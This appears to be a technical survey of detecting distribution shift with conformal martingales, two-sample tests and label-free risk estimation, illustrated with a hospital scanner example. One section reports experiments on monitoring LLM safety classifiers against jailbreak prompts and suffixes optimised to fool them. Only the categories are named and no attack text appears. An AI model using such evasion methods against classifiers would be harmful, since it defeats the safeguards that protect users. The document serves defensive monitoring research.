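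### Does exchangeability beg the question?

One objection to conformal prediction is that it assumes past and future cases are exchangeable, which a hospital cannot check because it has only past ones. Correia and Louizos describe the condition as difficult to verify and often violated. Researchers tend to test coverage by splitting one dataset at random into calibration and test cases, which, as Cauchois and colleagues note, makes the two sets exchangeable by construction. Measuring 90% coverage on such a split shows that the software works, but gives very little evidence about coverage for next year's patients.

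The objection is correct, but past data can still refute exchangeability even though they cannot establish it for the future. If cases are exchangeable, their conformal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with random tie-breaking), and a gambler who bets against this as the cases arrive cannot expect to win, so large winnings are evidence of a change. Splitting the data by date, as Lee did, is also a fairer test than a random split because it lets changes over time affect the measured coverage.

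Two of the alternatives also depend on unverifiable assumptions. Weighted conformal prediction replaces exchangeability with the assumption that $P(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same, which a hospital cannot check without new diagnoses. Cauchois and colleagues cite an argument by the statistician Michael Jordan that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other changes, especially when there are unrecorded causes. Their own method assumes a limit on the size of the shift. Adaptive conformal inference needs no such assumption, but it guarantees coverage only as a long-run average and constantly needs new labels.

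The hospital can do better by making exchangeability true by design, at least for a while. It can choose 50 of this month's scans at random and obtain confirmed diagnoses for them. These scans are exchangeable with the rest of the month's scans, whatever happened to the scanners last year. If coverage is still 90%, about 45 of the 50 prediction sets will contain the true label. If it has fallen to 62%, only about 31 will, a difference too large to attribute to chance in most samples. The same 50 scans can then serve as a new calibration set for the rest of the month. The method requires 50 confirmed diagnoses, some of which may involve a biopsy that the patient does not otherwise need, and it does not protect against a change in scanners next month.

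## Detecting that the distribution has changed

A detector of distribution change tests the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm when the new data would be improbable under that hypothesis. Its false-alarm probability is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power is the probability of an alarm after a real change. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a change may be too small to show up in the data so far. An alarm does not prove that a change is harmful. Standard tests raised alarms on all eight of Lee's supply-chain tasks, although coverage barely changed on one of them.

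The hospital with two scanners could test once whether this month's scans differ from last year's. It could also monitor scans as they arrive, to raise an alarm soon after a change. It would then want a short detection delay, which is the number of cases between the change and the alarm. Monitoring a stream needs different methods from comparing two batches.

### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. For single numbers, such as a classifier's tumour scores, a standard choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples:

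$$D = \sup_x \left|\hat F_{\text{old}}(x) - \hat F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

Here $\hat F(x)$ is the share of a sample's scores no larger than $x$. If 70% of 100 old scores are at most 0.5, but only 45% of 100 new ones are, then $D$ is at least 0.25. If both samples came from the same distribution, $D$ would exceed about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the hospital has good evidence of a change. With 10,000 scores in each sample, the threshold drops to about 0.02, and the test will detect differences too small to matter.

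A scan has millions of pixels, so the KS test does not apply to it directly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pairs of cases using a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar cases. It adds the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. For suitable kernels, the value computed from the full distributions, rather than from samples, is zero only if the distributions are identical. To see how large a value chance can produce, an analyst can shuffle the pooled cases into two groups many times and repeat the calculation each time.

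In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst trains a classifier on half of the cases to tell old from new, then tests it on the other half. If the distribution has not changed and there are equal numbers of old and new cases, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 100 test cases, it would get 59 or more right by chance only 4.4% of the time.

When a classifier is used to detect shift, it is essential to test it on examples it has not learned from. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) randomly split prompts from a single source into groups of 300 and 200, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart using the 768 numbers with which a language model represented each prompt. The classifier was right on 94% of the prompts it had learned from, but no better than chance on the rest. With so many numbers and so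 few prompts, it could find a rule that separated the training prompts even though the groups were random.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many of these methods in *Failing Loudly* (2019). They altered standard image datasets by adding noise, rotating images, removing some of the cases in a class or inserting adversarial examples. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of images available (10 to 10,000). Most of their detectors reduced each image to fewer numbers, then applied a two-sample test. The best overall took the class probabilities from an already trained classifier and ran a KS test on each, correcting for the number of tests. This method is convenient for anyone already using a classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Its success was a little surprising, because the theory behind using those outputs assumed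 label shift.

### Why a repeated test raises false alarms

Suppose the hospital runs a two-sample test at the 5% level every week. If the weekly results are independent and the distribution does not change, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the same problem for single cases. A rule with a 5% error rate may flag one normal case in twenty, which produces many false alarms when there are many cases.

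The hospital could run each test at the 0.1% level instead, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm across 52 weekly tests near 5%. But it would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and the 5% limit would hold for only a year. Separate tests also don't combine evidence across weeks, so a modest change might make every week look slightly odd without ever triggering an alarm.

### Betting that something has changed

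Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced a better method, the conformal test martingale, in 2003. It tracks the accumulated evidence of a change in distribution as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1. In 2021 Vovk, Petej and colleagues argued in *Retrain or not retrain* that developers should run such a test on top of their prediction algorithm to detect when it needs retraining.

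1. Choose a betting function $f$, which must be non-negative and have an area of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The choice may depend on earlier cases but not on the new one.
2. Compute the conformal p-value $p$ of the new case by ranking its nonconformity score among all scores so far.
3. Multiply the wealth by $f(p)$.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm probability.

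If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values (with random tie-breaking) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The expected multiplier is then the area under $f$, which is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A process with this property is a martingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ cases,

$$\Pr\left(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

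To see why, suppose $\alpha$ is 1% and the gambler stops on reaching 100. Stopping cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the chance of ever reaching 100 is $q$, the expected wealth is at least $100q$, so $q$ is at most 1%. This bound covers all future scans, so the hospital can check the wealth after every scan for as long as it likes.

For example, the betting function $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ multiplies the wealth by 5 when $p = 0.01$, leaves it unchanged when $p = 0.25$ and halves it when $p = 1$. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$, which is past the threshold of 100. The ordinary formula for p-values gives a minimum of $1/(n+1)$ with $n$ reference scores, so a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 reference scores.

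The choice of betting strategy affects the test's power but not its false-alarm guarantee. *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, from the documentation for the open-source library MAPIE, demonstrates two strategies. The "jumper" strategy doesn't need to estimate the distribution of the p-values, but it reacts mainly to departures in one direction. The "plug-in" strategy estimates the distribution from past p-values, so it can respond to more kinds of change after a warm-up period.

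### The cost of a long quiet period

The gambler usually loses money before the distribution changes. The average multiplier is 1, but it combines rare large gains with frequent small losses. For the bet above, the average logarithm of the multiplier is $\ln 0.5 + 0.5 \approx -0.19$, so wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per case. The gambler needs three p-values of 0.01 to reach 100 from the start, about nine after 50 ordinary scans, and about 483 after 4,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

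CUSUM, an old remedy, compares the current wealth with its lowest past value instead of its starting value. Three p-values of 0.01 are then once again enough to raise an alarm, however long the quiet period was. But the guarantee is weaker. A threshold of 100 now ensures only that the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 100 cases. Raising this to 10,000 cases takes six such p-values instead of three.

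The two guarantees suit different users. If the average run length is finite, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. A high average doesn't rule out early false alarms, since a few very long runs can raise the average. A hospital that can check an alarm in ten minutes may accept a guarantee on the average run length, but one that switches off its software at every alarm would probably prefer a limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm.

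Bhattacharyya and Ramdas keep that stricter limit by dividing the initial stake among many gamblers, one starting at each case. The shares add up to 1, so the total wealth is still a martingale. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing on earlier cases, but has only a small share to bet. If the share for case $k$ is proportional to $k^{-1.1}$, as in one of their simulations, ten p-values of 0.01 are enough to signal a change after 4,000 ordinary scans, whereas a single gambler would need 483.

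In that simulation, the scores had a standard deviation of 1 and their mean rose from 0 to 1.2. For the latest changes tested, the median delay was about 1/350 of the standard method's. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that, for late changes, a version that learns its scores has a delay of about $\ln T / \mathrm{KL}$, where $T$ is the number of cases before the change and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from the new distribution can be told from data from the old. To first order, no detector with the same false-alarm limit can have a shorter delay.

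### Should the reference set grow?

The standard method adds every new case to the reference set, including cases from after the change. Suppose the hospital has 20 scans from scanner A when it switches to scanner B, and every scan from B scores higher than every scan from A. The first scan from B has the smallest possible p-value. After 20 scans from B, half of the reference set comes from B, and the next p-value can be anywhere from near 0 to 0.5. After 180, it can be as high as 0.9. With the bet above, wealth stops growing on average once about 68% of the reference set comes from B. A change this large would normally trigger the alarm before then, but a subtle one might not.

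This contamination is worst when the change comes early. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), ran the standard martingale 50 times on streams with a harmful shift in label frequencies. When the shift was present from the first case, the martingales did not grow, because data drawn entirely from the new distribution are exchangeable. When the shift came shortly after the start, only a small fraction of runs detected it, although it cut accuracy by more than 10%. Restarting the bets does not solve this, because the problem is in the p-values.

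An alternative is to freeze the reference set. New cases then cannot contaminate it, but the p-values are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same sample. Suppose each hospital freezes 99 scores. On average, 1% of future scores will exceed the highest of them, but at about one hospital in seven more than 2% will, because the highest reference score happens to be low. A gambler who notices the resulting excess of small p-values can profit from it indefinitely, even though the distribution has not changed. Three papers from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

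Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, charge the gambler for the uncertainty. Let $\hat p$ be the share of frozen scores that are no larger than the new one, so that its average should be about ½ if nothing has changed. For a bet of size $\eta$ between −1 and 1, the wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \kappa\left[\eta\left(\hat p - \tfrac12\right) - |\eta|\,\epsilon\right].$$

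The constant $\kappa$ keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. The term $\epsilon$ allows for error in the frozen distribution. In the simplest version it is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of reference scores and $\delta$ is the chance that the true error exceeds $\epsilon$. For $\delta = 5\%$, $\epsilon$ is 0.04 with 1,000 reference scores and 0.30 with 20. Since $\hat p$ can differ from ½ by at most ½, a hospital with 20 scores would detect only drastic changes. The total false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$, or 9.75% if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%.

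Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the dependence exactly and need no charge. The $n$ frozen scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the next score falls in gap $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n+t},$$

where $t$ is the number of the new case and $N_j$ counts earlier new cases in that gap. Each arrival in a gap is evidence that the gap covers more probability than average. With 99 frozen scores, the chance that three new scores in a row exceed all of them is therefore

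$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{2}{101}\times\frac{3}{102},$$

almost six times the one in a million that independence would imply. The gambler bets against these corrected odds, and the total false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$. This is an average over possible reference sets, however, and an individual hospital's set may be worse.

Kuang and Xia tested the method on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. They monitored the uncertainty of an image classifier's predictions and counted how many corrupted images each detector needed to raise an alarm in 80% of trials. The corruption began with the first image, which makes the change hard to detect with a growing reference set.

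| Clean reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Standard, growing set | Conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The differences were smaller with 1,000 reference scores. In nine simulations taken from Shaer and colleagues, the new method needed 10–23% fewer cases than the conditional martingale. But a small frozen reference set limits what any method can detect. Kuang and Xia prove that endless monitoring reveals the new distribution but adds no information about the old one. By their formula, any distribution-free detector with a 5% false-alarm limit has at most a 72% chance of ever raising the alarm when there are 20 reference scores, the old scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the mean rises by 0.5.

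Frozen sets also fail to solve the problem of the long quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses it by starting a new conditional martingale at every case, again with a share of a single stake. Each new gambler divides its wealth among cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower scores, favouring the mixtures that would have earned most since it started. The user chooses only $\alpha$ and $\delta$, whereas the original version also needed a warm-up length, a minimum bet and other settings.

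In a simulation where scores rose by one standard deviation, the conditional martingale's median delay grew from 24 cases when the change was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 cases. The restarting version's delay grew by only 2 to 4 cases each time the period before the change became 2.7 times longer. In a test with 1,000 reference images, where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the restarting version's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the conditional martingale. Liu and colleagues also prove that some logarithmic growth in delay is unavoidable for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

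The restarting version keeps $\epsilon$, so it still needs a large reference set. It also responds only when the average of $\hat p$ moves away from ½. If scores become more spread out in both directions, the high and low values can cancel. Kuang and Xia simulated a 50% increase in the standard deviation, and the conditional and standard martingales detected almost none of these changes within 1,000 cases. A version of their own method that bets on distance from the middle detected nearly all of them.

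Neither Kuang and Xia nor Liu and colleagues compared their detector with the other's. On present evidence, the predictive rank martingale looks better for a hospital with a few dozen reference scans, and the restarting version looks better for a hospital that has a large archive and expects a late change. Adding new cases to the reference set does less harm when the archive is large, because they take a long time to make up most of it.

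### Monitoring safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment shows how much harder these guarantees are to obtain in practice. It used safety classifiers, which score prompts to a language model for harmfulness. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. The detector used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with an initial set of the same size. Leong ran four classifiers on five kinds of change, with 20 random seeds and both window sizes, or 800 combinations in all.

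The changed prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), harmful text inside long documents, public jailbreak prompts designed to get round safety rules, and harmful requests with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. The table gives the mean detection delay, counted in prompts, and the false-alarm rate on streams without a change.

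| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long document | Jailbreak | Optimised suffix | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The detector succeeded in 86.8% of the combinations. Success meant that it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream that did not change. All 800 changed streams eventually caused an alarm, so every failure was a false alarm. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

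These figures probably overstate how well the detector works. Most changed streams replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which a safety classifier should score differently even when it is working well, so Leong describes the experiment as measuring a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The "long document" results are even weaker evidence because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, and for 200 of the 300 examples the classifier received only the harmless opening.

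Ordinary variety in traffic also caused false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five kinds of source, including code and creative writing, the KS detector's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing a new threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Leong also tried a betting detector with 50 overlapping martingales and a frozen reference set of 500 scores. Its bet, $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$, belongs to the same family as the bet in the worked example. The detector raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams for each classifier, but Leong calls its guarantee "nominal". The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a frozen reference set does not ensure. Even if it did, the guarantee would cover only 50 prompts, and the test streams were much longer. The low false-alarm rate is also less reassuring because Leong drew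 the unchanged streams from the same 500 scores that formed the reference set.

The betting detector raised fewer false alarms, but it did not detect changes better overall. When harmful prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic, it caught 13% of the changes for Llama Guard 3, while the KS detector caught 97%. An earlier version of the study reported that another betting test detected weak changes better than the KS test. Leong withdrew this claim after finding that the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS test only 100. When both tests had the same information, the KS test detected changes faster.

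### Ignoring changes that can be corrected

A detector that responds to every change may be a nuisance. If the hospital already reweights its predictions for a new mix of scanners, it wants an alarm only when the reweighting fails. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) develops a weighted conformal martingale that adapts to mild covariate shift and is designed to raise an alarm for changes it cannot adapt to.

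Weights alter the p-values. Take the hospital's 100 reference scans, of which 90 come from scanner A with a density ratio of about 0.22 and ten come from B with a ratio of 8. A new scan from B has a high score, which only five reference scans match or exceed, all of them from B. Its ordinary p-value is $6/101 \approx 0.06$, which looks suspicious. The weighted p-value counts each of those five scans, and the new one, eight times:

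$$\frac{5 \times 8 + 8}{100 + 8} \approx 0.44$$

This score is normal for a scan from B, so the gambler gains nothing from it. If scans from B began to score higher than earlier scans from B, the weighted p-values would become small and the gambler's wealth would grow. Prinster and colleagues also try to identify whether an alarm was caused by concept shift or by an extreme covariate shift, in which the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, like scans from an unknown scanner C.

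The method depends on good estimates of the density ratios, and these estimates can fail without any visible error. Leong estimated the ratios with a classifier that separated old prompts from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated them so completely that every old prompt received the same minimum weight, so the weighting made no correction. Reducing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers before estimating the ratios restored useful weights for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on the jailbreak prompts.

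### When the inputs look the same

The hardest change to detect is one that does not affect the distribution of inputs. Suppose the distribution of images stays the same, with half of all scans showing a bright patch, but the probability of a tumour given a patch falls from 55% to 20%. Without a patch, it remains 5%. A detector that uses only the images will then raise an alarm with probability equal to its false-alarm probability, whatever test it uses and however many scans it processes. The classifier's scores do not help, because they are calculated from the images.

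Labels make the change visible because, in this example, the share of patients with tumours falls from 30% to 12.5% and the share of tumour scans with a patch falls from 92% to 80%. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) provides a separate martingale for each change. The first is computed from the sequence of labels and grows when their frequencies change. The second ranks each case only among earlier cases with the same label, so it grows when tumour scans start to look different from earlier tumour scans. With suitable scores and independent randomisation, their product is also a valid test of exchangeability.

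*A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) tests whether two labelled batches have the same conditional distribution of label given input, even if their inputs are distributed differently. It uses density ratios to correct for the difference in inputs, then compares ranks.

The hospital may need only a few labels if it knows which scans to check. It could take biopsies from 20 patients with a bright patch and raise an alarm if six or fewer have tumours. If the old rate of 55% still holds, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the rate has fallen to 20%, the chance of detecting the change is about 91%. But the hospital must first suspect the bright patches, and nothing in the unlabelled scans would give it a reason to.

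## Judging whether a change does harm when labels are missing

A change in distribution is harmful if it raises a predictor's risk by more than the user can accept. By this definition, many changes are harmless, and some reduce the risk. If the two-scanner hospital sends every patient to scanner A, the classifier's error rate falls from 7.5% to 5%. A good change detector would still raise an alarm, because a tenth of the old scans came from scanner B and none of the new ones do. If the hospital instead replaces scanner A with another scanner whose images look different, and the classifier also errs on 5% of those images, the overall error rate stays at 7.5%.

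How bad a change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on images corrupted by motion blur, a zigzag line or a sideways shift of the digit. Only the sideways shift consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points, although a person would probably find the shifted digits the easiest to read.

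### Tracking risk when labels arrive

If the hospital eventually learns some diagnoses, it can monitor the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that ignores harmless changes. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable false-alarm probability $\delta$, then follows these steps.

1. From labelled source cases, compute an upper confidence bound $\hat U$ on the source risk, with a probability of at most $\delta/2$ of being too low.
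2. After each labelled target case, compute a lower confidence bound $\hat L_t$ on the target risk. The probability that this bound is ever too high, at any time, must also be at most $\delta/2$.
3. Raise an alarm when $\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon$.

If the target risk is within the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, which has probability at most $\delta$. The hospital can therefore check after every diagnosis without raising more false alarms.

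One way to compute the lower bound uses the betting idea behind test martingales. For each candidate error rate, an imaginary gambler bets that the true rate is higher. The lower bound is the smallest candidate for which the gambler's wealth has not reached $2/\delta$.

Suppose the hospital measures a source error of 7.5% on 1,000 scans, adds 2.5 points for uncertainty and tolerates a rise of 5 points. It then raises an alarm when it can conclude that the target error exceeds 15%. A suitable bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $25/15 \approx 1.67$ after each mistake and by $75/85 \approx 0.88$ after each correct answer. If the true error is 25%, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.034 per label. For $\delta = 5\%$ the wealth must reach 40, which takes about 110 labels. If the true error is 18%, even the best bet needs about 1,100. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence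 sequences* (2023) derives a similar relation for a related method, whose expected delay depends inversely on the increase in risk.

The test also works when the target distribution keeps drifting, but it measures the average risk over all target cases so far, which dilutes a late change. If the error jumps from 7.5% to 25% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 750 cases to reach 15%. Starting a new test at every case avoids this, but the guarantee then applies only to the average time before a false alarm.

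The labelled cases must also be representative. If the hospital biopsies only the patients the classifier flags, it will count the false alarms but not the missed tumours. It needs diagnoses for a random sample of all patients, or weights that correct for how it chose which patients to biopsy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) studies the same monitoring problem using prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases.

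### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Without any target labels, no method can estimate the target error for every possible change. The argument has three premises.

1. The estimator uses only labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases.
2. Two possible worlds have the same source distribution and the same distribution of target inputs.
3. There are two labels, and every target label in the second world is the opposite of the label in the first.

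The first two premises imply that the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimates do too. The third implies that a classifier with a 25% error rate in the first world has a 75% error rate in the second. An estimate of 25% is therefore correct in the first world but 50 points too low in the second. An estimate of 50% is off by 25 points in both, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

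The argument also works in more realistic cases than a reversal of all the labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows this by comparing covariate shift with label shift. Suppose 10% of patients are sick, and the earlier test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A classifier that calls every patient who tests positive sick is wrong for 10% of patients. Now suppose the share of positive results rises from 18% to 50%.

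If this is label shift, half of the patients are now sick, and the error rate is still 10%. If it is covariate shift, a positive patient still has a 50% chance of being sick and a negative patient about a 1% chance, so the error rate is about 26%. The test results are the same in both cases. The hospital may know of an epidemic, which would favour label shift, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

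Garg and colleagues prove more generally that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only when the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine $Q(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Knowing $Q(y \mid x)$ would also be enough to construct the best possible predictor. Assuming covariate shift or label shift is sufficient, and the hospital can then reweight its source errors. Other estimators rely on different assumptions.

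### Three independent views

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent once the true label is known. The target distribution may otherwise differ greatly from the source. Their method uses moments, which are averages of products of the views' scores.

A simple case shows why three views are enough. Suppose three readers each look at a different part of a scan and answer "tumour" or "healthy". Reader $v$ is right with probability $p_v$ on both kinds of patient, and the readers' mistakes are independent. Let $c_v = 2p_v - 1$, and let $c_{12}$ be the rate at which readers 1 and 2 agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Independence implies that $c_{12} = c_1c_2$, and likewise for the other pairs, so

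$$c_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If readers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of scans, readers 1 and 3 on 70%, and readers 2 and 3 on 65%, then $c_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64$. So, without using any confirmed diagnoses, we can calculate that $c_1$ is 0.8 and reader 1 is right 90% of the time.

The equation also has the solution $c_1 = -0.8$, which would mean reader 1 is right only 10% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang give a similar example in which the definitions of the digits 0 and 1 swap after training. No one could detect this swap from unlabelled images. Their method chooses the assignment of labels with the lowest risk, so it is correct only if the model is still roughly aligned with the true labels.

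The full method works with any number of classes and with losses that add up across views. It estimates the average scores for each true class from products of two and three views. The number of unlabelled cases it needs grows with the number of classes, but not with the number of pixels. It needs more cases when a class is rare or when two classes get similar scores.

Steinhardt and Liang built each digit image from three randomly chosen images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 ordinary images and tested it on images that grew darker away from the centre. The estimates followed the true risk closely across the range of distortions. But this is weak evidence about real images, because they built the test images in a way that made the three views independent.

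The method can be badly wrong when the views share mistakes. If readers 1 and 2 are confused by the same artefacts and agree on 85% of scans instead of 74%, the formula estimates reader 1's accuracy at 98%, although it is still 90%. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. One of their extensions allows for known kinds of dependence, such as different ways of writing the digit 4.

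### Confidence and agreement

Garg and colleagues instead assume that the share of scans below a certain confidence threshold will still match the error rate after the shift. If a classifier errs on 7.5% of source scans, their method sets the threshold so that 7.5% of source scans fall below it. If 25% of target scans fall below the same threshold, the method estimates a target error of 25%. The classifier's confidence does not have to match its accuracy.

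They compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets. The best-performing version was off by an average of 0.8 points on natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its average error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews, 2.7 on satellite images and 3.9 on artificially corrupted small photographs.

The threshold method did much worse when familiar classes contained new subgroups, for example when a classifier trained on some kinds of animal was tested on other kinds in the same broad category. Its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four such datasets. The rival methods had errors of at least 20 points on all four, so the threshold method was more accurate than its rivals even where it was unreliable.

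Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, rely on a regularity in the behaviour of neural networks. Earlier work by Miller and colleagues had found that, on many shifts, networks' source and target accuracies lie close to a straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Finding $a$ and $b$ this way requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. They therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.3$, for example, a source accuracy of 92.5% gives an estimated target accuracy of about 84%.

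The table shows some of their results. $R^2$ measures how closely the agreement rates fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns give the average estimation error in percentage points.

| Target data | $R^2$ of agreement | Agreement method | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new small photographs) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new small photographs) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
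| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue scans) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The method was less accurate on the tissue scans and wildlife photographs, but a user could have taken the poor fit as a warning, without needing any target labels. The confidence threshold has no comparable check. However, the match between the two lines has been observed in neural networks but not proved, and it did not hold for the other kinds of classifier tested. Reversing every target label would change the accuracies but none of the agreement rates, so a good fit cannot rule out the second world.

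Both methods fail on the bright patch example. If the classifier calls every scan with a patch a tumour and every other scan healthy, its error rate rises from 25% to 42.5% when the relationship between patches and tumours changes. Neither method's estimate rises, because the images stay the same.

### Alarms without labels

Two further methods test whether performance has worsened instead of estimating the error rate. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) adapts the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing true errors with estimated ones. Because the estimates are imperfect, the method calibrates a threshold to control false alarms. It detected harmful covariate, label and temporal shifts in experiments on real data.

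This method assumes that signs of error learned from labelled data still indicate errors after the change. It could therefore miss a new artefact that produces confident mistakes. It would also miss the new meaning of the bright patch, because the estimated errors would stay the same.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a one-off test of whether accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is lower than on labelled test data by more than a chosen margin. Of nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, about 8,400 involved a fall in accuracy of more than 3 points, and the filter made the right decision in all of those. It was less decisive about smaller differences. The experiments reused one dataset and three trained models, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 separate shifts would. Like the sequential method, the filter works only if its signals relate to the classifier's mistakes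 in the same way after the change, so it also fails on the bright patch.

### When the average hides a failing class

An accurate estimate of average performance may miss serious harm to one class. Han and Qu (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift*, examined prediction sets for 60 human actions, such as reading and writing, recorded as moving skeletons, with different people in the training and test recordings. Average coverage stayed close to the 90% target, but coverage was about 70% for the worst class and below 80% for ten classes.

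The gap can be even larger on other data. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested models that match images to written class names, using sketches of objects as the target data. Average coverage was about 86%, but the worst class had no coverage. Chance cannot explain this, because with 50 images per class, a valid 90% method would almost never leave a class below 70%. The source data also did not identify the classes at risk. For one model, coverage by class correlated at 0.70 with accuracy on the sketches but only 0.14 with accuracy on the source images.

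In Han and Qu's first test, setting a separate threshold for each class from source labels closed much of the gap between the worst class and the best achievable result. But when they calibrated on one skeleton dataset and tested on another, recorded with a different sensor, ordinary prediction sets reached only about half of the target coverage on average, and one of the five shared actions had no coverage. Class thresholds from the source did not fix this, and they did not help on the sketches either.

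Han and Qu use another pair of indistinguishable worlds to prove that the difficulty is general. If both the inputs and their relation to the labels may change, a method without target labels cannot guarantee coverage for every class while keeping its prediction sets nearly as small as possible in every world. Including extra labels to guard against the worse world makes the sets unnecessarily large in the better one.

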